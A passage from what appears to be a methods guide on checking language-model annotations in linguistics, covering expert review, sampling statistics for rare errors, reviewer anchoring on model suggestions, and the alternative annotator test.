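| Reconstruction | No | No | No | Sometimes, for whole passages | No |

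## What can expert validation catch, and what does it miss?

Software can confirm that the word *caring* occurs in a TED talk and that Affect is a category in Appraisal Theory, but someone who knows the theory has to decide whether *caring* belongs in that category. Linguists therefore ask experts to check part of a model's annotations. Even a careful check can miss omissions and rare errors, and experts can be wrong too.

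### Blind labelling and output review

Experts can check a model in two ways. In blind labelling, they annotate a sample of texts without seeing the model's annotations, and the researcher compares the two sets of annotations. In output review, they judge whether each of the model's annotations is right.

Output review lets experts judge the label, the exact words a model marked and the reasons it gave. Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used it to check labels for cognitive biases in comments from covert AI agents. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 labelled 400 instances, 50 for each of eight categories. Two annotators judged whether each label was correct and covered the right words, and explained their disagreements in writing. The researchers then revised the procedure and retested the model on the same 400 instances. Its kappa with each annotator was at least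 0.715 in every category. These scores may be too high, because the researchers had already used those instances to improve the model.

Experts who review only a model's output can't find the items it missed. In the 2023 TED study, the linguist had to read five talks in full to find the 485 items that ChatGPT had missed. Blind labelling has the same problem if the expert sees only the words that the model marked. To measure recall, experts have to read some complete texts and mark every item themselves.

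### Errors of meaning

Experts can catch labels that misapply a definition. One category in Verma and colleagues' study was the affect heuristic, the habit of judging things by the feelings they arouse. The annotators often labeled a comment as biased merely because it was emotional, but the model didn't. No software check would have revealed that the model and the annotators were using different definitions.

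Errors of this kind can be very common. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, examined two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. For example, *every linguist reads* becomes ∀x (Linguist(x) → Reads(x)), meaning "for every x, if x is a linguist, then x reads". Two reviewers with training in logic checked part of each dataset:

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
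|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formulas | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| – with broken syntax | 29 | 3 |
| – with the wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |

Software can find most broken formulas, such as those with a missing bracket. But three quarters of the wrong formulas in FOLIO, and nearly all in MALLS, were well formed and meant something different from the sentence. Some left out information, and others gave words such as *every* the wrong scope. GPT-4 had generated the MALLS formulas. The dataset's creators had declared this part of it human-checked, but the check evidently missed many errors.

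The reviewers in the new study also disagreed on whether a formula was correct for 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries, and settled these cases by discussion. Each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half, so the second opinion may not have been fully independent.

Wrong reference labels can make a model look less accurate than it is. When Brunello and colleagues scored three models against the corrected FOLIO formulas, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from better prompts, because the researchers had also corrected the lists of symbols the models had to use.

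### Rare errors and small samples

If a share *p* of a model's annotations is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen annotations contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of annotations are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A linguist who checks 300 annotations and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. In a corpus of a million annotations, that allows up to about 10,000 errors. If the linguist finds one error in the sample, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

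When experts find no errors in a random sample of n annotations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. To show at that confidence level that fewer than one annotation in a thousand is wrong, they would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

A random sample also contains few examples of a rare category. If a category makes up 2% of the annotations, a sample of 300 will include about six examples of it. Even if all six are right, the true error rate for that category could be as high as 39%. If the linguist instead checks 60 annotations from the category and finds no errors, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

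These calculations assume that the linguist draws each annotation independently from the whole corpus, but hallucinations can cluster. All eight questions that ChatGPT fabricated in the economics articles came from three of the five extracts, so a check of the other two would have found none. Checking a few annotations from each of many texts is therefore better than checking many from a few.

The result of expert validation applies only to the kind of material the linguist sampled and the version of the model that produced the sample. If all the checked texts are news reports, the error rate in medical documents remains unknown.

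### When reviewers see the model's answer

A plausible label can influence the person who is supposed to check it. In the experiment behind *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded conversations. The main part used 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 labels for themes such as mistrust and health education. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while a control group saw none:

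| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its F1 score rose only because the human labels had moved towards them. The change would also have affected a study's findings, since "basing decisions on data" went from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to joint second. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

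The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds in the control group, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

An F1 score based on labels that GPT-4 influenced is not an independent test of GPT-4. But the experiment does not prove that the suggestions were bad. Workers without suggestions often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have drawn attention to themes that workers would otherwise have overlooked.

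Experts may also be swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts who labelled the topics of paragraphs worked 133.5% faster when they saw a model's suggestions, and tended to agree heavily with them. Yet the model's precision was only 44.0% and its recall 57.7% when measured against the labels of experts who had seen no suggestions.

The number of corrections that reviewers make is hard to interpret. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system in which experts edit a model's assessments of clinical trials. Seeing the model's output may influence the experts, so few edits could mean that the model is accurate or that the experts trust it too much. Experts can avoid this problem by writing down their own label before they look at the model's label and reasons.

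### Who counts as an expert?

Under the definition Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) give in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, a statement that expresses no doubt is a hallucination if an expert capable of assessing it finds it incoherent, false or unverified. They also argue, from a case study with 64 questions about medicine and politics, that experts should help create a test from the start instead of only reviewing the results. In linguistic annotation, experts would therefore help define the categories and write the guidelines, but researchers would still have to decide who is capable of judging.

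*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) compared how students, a senior researcher and language models annotated evaluative language in TED talks. It used whole sentences, whereas the 2023 study dealt mostly with single words. Annotators decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, assigned it to one or more of the categories Affect, Judgement and Appreciation.

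The 24 students were studying linguistics and learned Appraisal Theory in a one-semester class. Two of them labelled each of 22 talks. A senior researcher with experience of the theory labelled 20 sentences from each talk, 440 in total, and the study used these labels as its gold standard. The three models, Qwen3-30B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, are all open-weight, so the results may not carry over to closed models.

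The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for more than two annotators:

| Annotators | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
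| Llama and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models seem to have agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did, although the scores are not fully comparable because the score for the two students and the senior researcher also reflects disagreements between the students. If that score is roughly the average of the three pairs, alpha between a student and the senior researcher averaged about 0.26 for Affect, 0.15 for Judgement and 0.28 for Appreciation. Every model scored higher than these estimates, but none scored well.

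The study's best F1 scores look more favourable. Qwen reached 0.79 for deciding whether a sentence was evaluative, but on a small set that the researchers used to develop their prompts. In the main test, its average F1 over evaluative and non-evaluative sentences was 0.68. The researchers then trained Qwen further on 60% of the gold standard and tested it on the rest. The training raised its F1 for finding evaluative sentences from 0.69 to 0.77.

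The extra training did not help Qwen with the three categories. Its average F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.30, though the two scores are not quite comparable because the original score assumed one category per sentence and the retrained model could give several. Before this training, all three models overused Affect, as ChatGPT had done in 2023. They found 84% to 90% of the sentences that expressed Affect, but only 16% to 22% of those that expressed Judgement.

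A semester of training was evidently not enough to make the students reliable. One student labelled *And I remember we got really badly lost* as not evaluative, perhaps because of a lapse in attention. Another labelled *I think it's been a weird 100 years* as Judgement, although the sentence evaluates a period of time, not a person's behaviour. The students also had no chance to compare and revise their labels, and all of them annotated in a foreign language.

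Annotators can agree with each other and still misunderstand the scheme. On talks about entertainment, the students agreed with each other comparatively well, but their agreement with the senior researcher was among the lowest for any topic. Without the senior researcher's labels for comparison, the students' labels for these talks would have looked like some of the best in the study.

Specialists can be inconsistent too. The guidelines limited annotation to the speaker's own emotions, and the researchers criticise a student for choosing Affect for a sentence about people who *didn't really like the music*. Yet they treat *furious* in *the biologists get furious with me* as an emotion that both students should have labelled, although it describes the biologists, not the speaker.

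Imamovic and colleagues conclude that a model can come close to the level of a senior researcher. The low alphas do not support this. The study also had only one senior researcher, so we cannot tell how well two would have agreed. If their alpha for Judgement were also about 0.3, the problem would lie mainly in the scheme or the guidelines. If it were 0.8, the models would still be far below expert agreement.

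### Letting a model guide or replace the reviewers

To save expert time, Brunello and colleagues used a language model to choose which formulas people should check. The model judged each formula and proposed a replacement if it found a fault, and people reviewed the entries it flagged. The FOLIO dataset reached 90% accuracy after they had reviewed about 20% of the entries. Without the model's guidance, they would have needed to review more than 76%.

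Human corrections explain only part of this improvement. Since 57.5% of the formulas were already right, correcting a further 20% would raise the total to at most 77.5%. The rest of the gain must have come from formulas that the model rewrote and nobody checked. This is an efficient way to improve a dataset, but it does not replace checking a random sample of the finished annotations, including those the model labels correct.

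*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested what happens when models replace human reviewers altogether. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. Researchers use such pairs to test what language models know about grammar, and ask native speakers to confirm the intended answers, but speakers don't always confirm them. For example, the creators of one pair intended *James is pleasant to flee from* to be the acceptable sentence, but only half of the judges preferred it to *James is apt to flee from*.

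Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs that about 20 people each had judged. In 19 of these pairs, at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Three closed models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) then chose the more natural sentence in each pair:

| Reviewer | Agreement with the majority of the other judges | Share of problem pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
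| Five people, by majority | 93.4% | 44% |
| One model | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |

A program that always chose the intended sentence would agree with the majority about 95% of the time but find none of the problem pairs. So although a single model scores better than five people on agreement, this doesn't show that it finds more of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 19 such pairs. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models found 38% to 46% of the problem pairs, much closer to the 50% that one person found.

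The models' errors also made other language models look more accurate. Tang and Qu tested ten open-weight models on pairs whose intended answer most people supported. These ten were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that Gemini had flagged as doubtful than on the rest. Removing the flagged pairs raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. When the experiment was repeated in Dutch, accuracy was 13.4 points lower on the flagged pairs.

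Tang and Qu suggest that the models share preferences because they were trained on similar texts, but did not test this explanation. A linguist who deletes every example that a model flags as doubtful could lose dialect forms and rare constructions that speakers accept. Sending the flagged examples to several people for review is safer.

### The alternative annotator test

A kappa of 0.6 between a model and a linguist may be disappointing or excellent, depending on how well linguists agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore tests whether the model represents a group of human annotators about as well as one of the group's members does. The paper recommends using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

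Suppose linguists A, B and C label *we'll arrive by five o'clock*. A chooses PREDICTION, while B, C and the model choose PROMISE. The test leaves out each linguist in turn:

- Without A, the model agrees with both remaining linguists, and A agrees with neither. The model does better than A.
- Without B, the model and B each agree with C but not with A. This is a tie, which counts in favour of both.
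- Without C, there is another tie, for the same reason.

The researcher repeats this for every sentence. For each linguist, ρ_f is the share of sentences on which the model does at least as well as the linguist, and ρ_h is the share on which the linguist does at least as well as the model. The model beats that linguist if a statistical test shows that

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

Here ε is an allowance for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for online workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple comparisons. On nine of the ten datasets they tried, at least one of six models passed with some prompt.

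The allowance for experts is generous. With 400 sentences, a model could pass even if each linguist did better than the model on 20% of them and worse on 5%. In that case ρ_f is 0.80 and ρ_h is 0.95, so ρ_f is above the threshold of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75.

Rare labels make the test even easier to pass. Suppose two of 100 sentences contain an apology, all three linguists find both, and the model labels every sentence as a non-apology. Then ρ_f is 0.98 and ρ_h is 1, so the model passes easily although its recall for apologies is zero. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for unevenly distributed labels, which a linguist should use when labels are rare.

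If only one expert is available, researchers can use the test to compare how closely the model and non-experts match the expert. The models in the study of TED sentences might well pass this version against the students, but that would be a weak reason to trust the models, because the students often disagreed with the expert. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a model look good, and ask them to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

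*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version for projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may increase by at most 10%. If the human annotators have an alpha of 0.60, the group with the model must therefore score above 0.56, with enough data to rule out chance. This version handles the apology example better because replacing one linguist with the model would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.5, so the model should fail.

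Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model could process every kind of data. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each. Every model passed on opinions in restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90 and no group that included a model exceeded 0.61. About 100 items were often enough for a reliable result. The researchers recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because random labels can pass when annotators hardly agree.

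A model that passes can acceptably replace one annotator in a group, but its labels may still be wrong. Both tests also assume that the people and the model label the same items, so they can't detect fabricated or missing words unless the linguist turns the task into a decision about each sentence, such as whether it contains an evaluation.

### A worked example

Suppose a linguist wants to compare evaluative words in 1,000 newspaper editorials and 1,000 blog posts. Two linguists who know Appraisal Theory first label ten other texts independently, discuss their disagreements and improve the guidelines. They then choose a prompt and a model version and use them to annotate the corpus. Software removes every item that is not in the text, leaving 100,000 items, of which 60,000 are labelled Appreciation, 30,000 Judgement and 10,000 Affect.

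The two linguists check these samples:

| Sample | Selection | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 extracts of about 500 words | 20 from each text type, each from a different text | Read in full and mark every evaluative word | Measure recall and precision |
| 600 words that the model marked | 100 from each category in each text type | Label each word in context | Measure errors in each category |
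| 120 words that the model did not mark | Random, mixed in with the 600 | Label each word in context | Stop the linguists from assuming that every word is evaluative |

Two linguists independently label all the words, working from the extracts without seeing the model's labels. At 30 seconds per word, the 720 separate words would take each linguist six hours. They record how well they agree and settle their differences before comparing their labels with the model's.

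If the editorial extracts contain 400 evaluative words and the model finds 320 of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because words from the same extract are not independent.

The 600 words include the same number from each category, so the linguist has to weight the results. Suppose the model was wrong for 5% of the words it labelled Appreciation, 10% of those it labelled Judgement and 30% of those it labelled Affect, in both text types. The overall error rate is

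0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 9%

A simple average of the three rates would be 15%, because it gives the rare category Affect the same weight as the common ones. With 200 words checked per category, the interval for Judgement runs from about 7% to 15%.

The linguists wait until this stage to read the model's explanations and sort its errors into unsupported labels and reasonable disagreements. They should also re-examine some labels on which they and the model agreed. If they reconsider only the disagreements, changing their own labels can raise the model's score but not lower it.

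The linguist can also use the fully read extracts to correct the study's totals statistically. But if they rewrite the prompt because the model annotated Affect poorly, they will need a fresh sample to check the new annotations.
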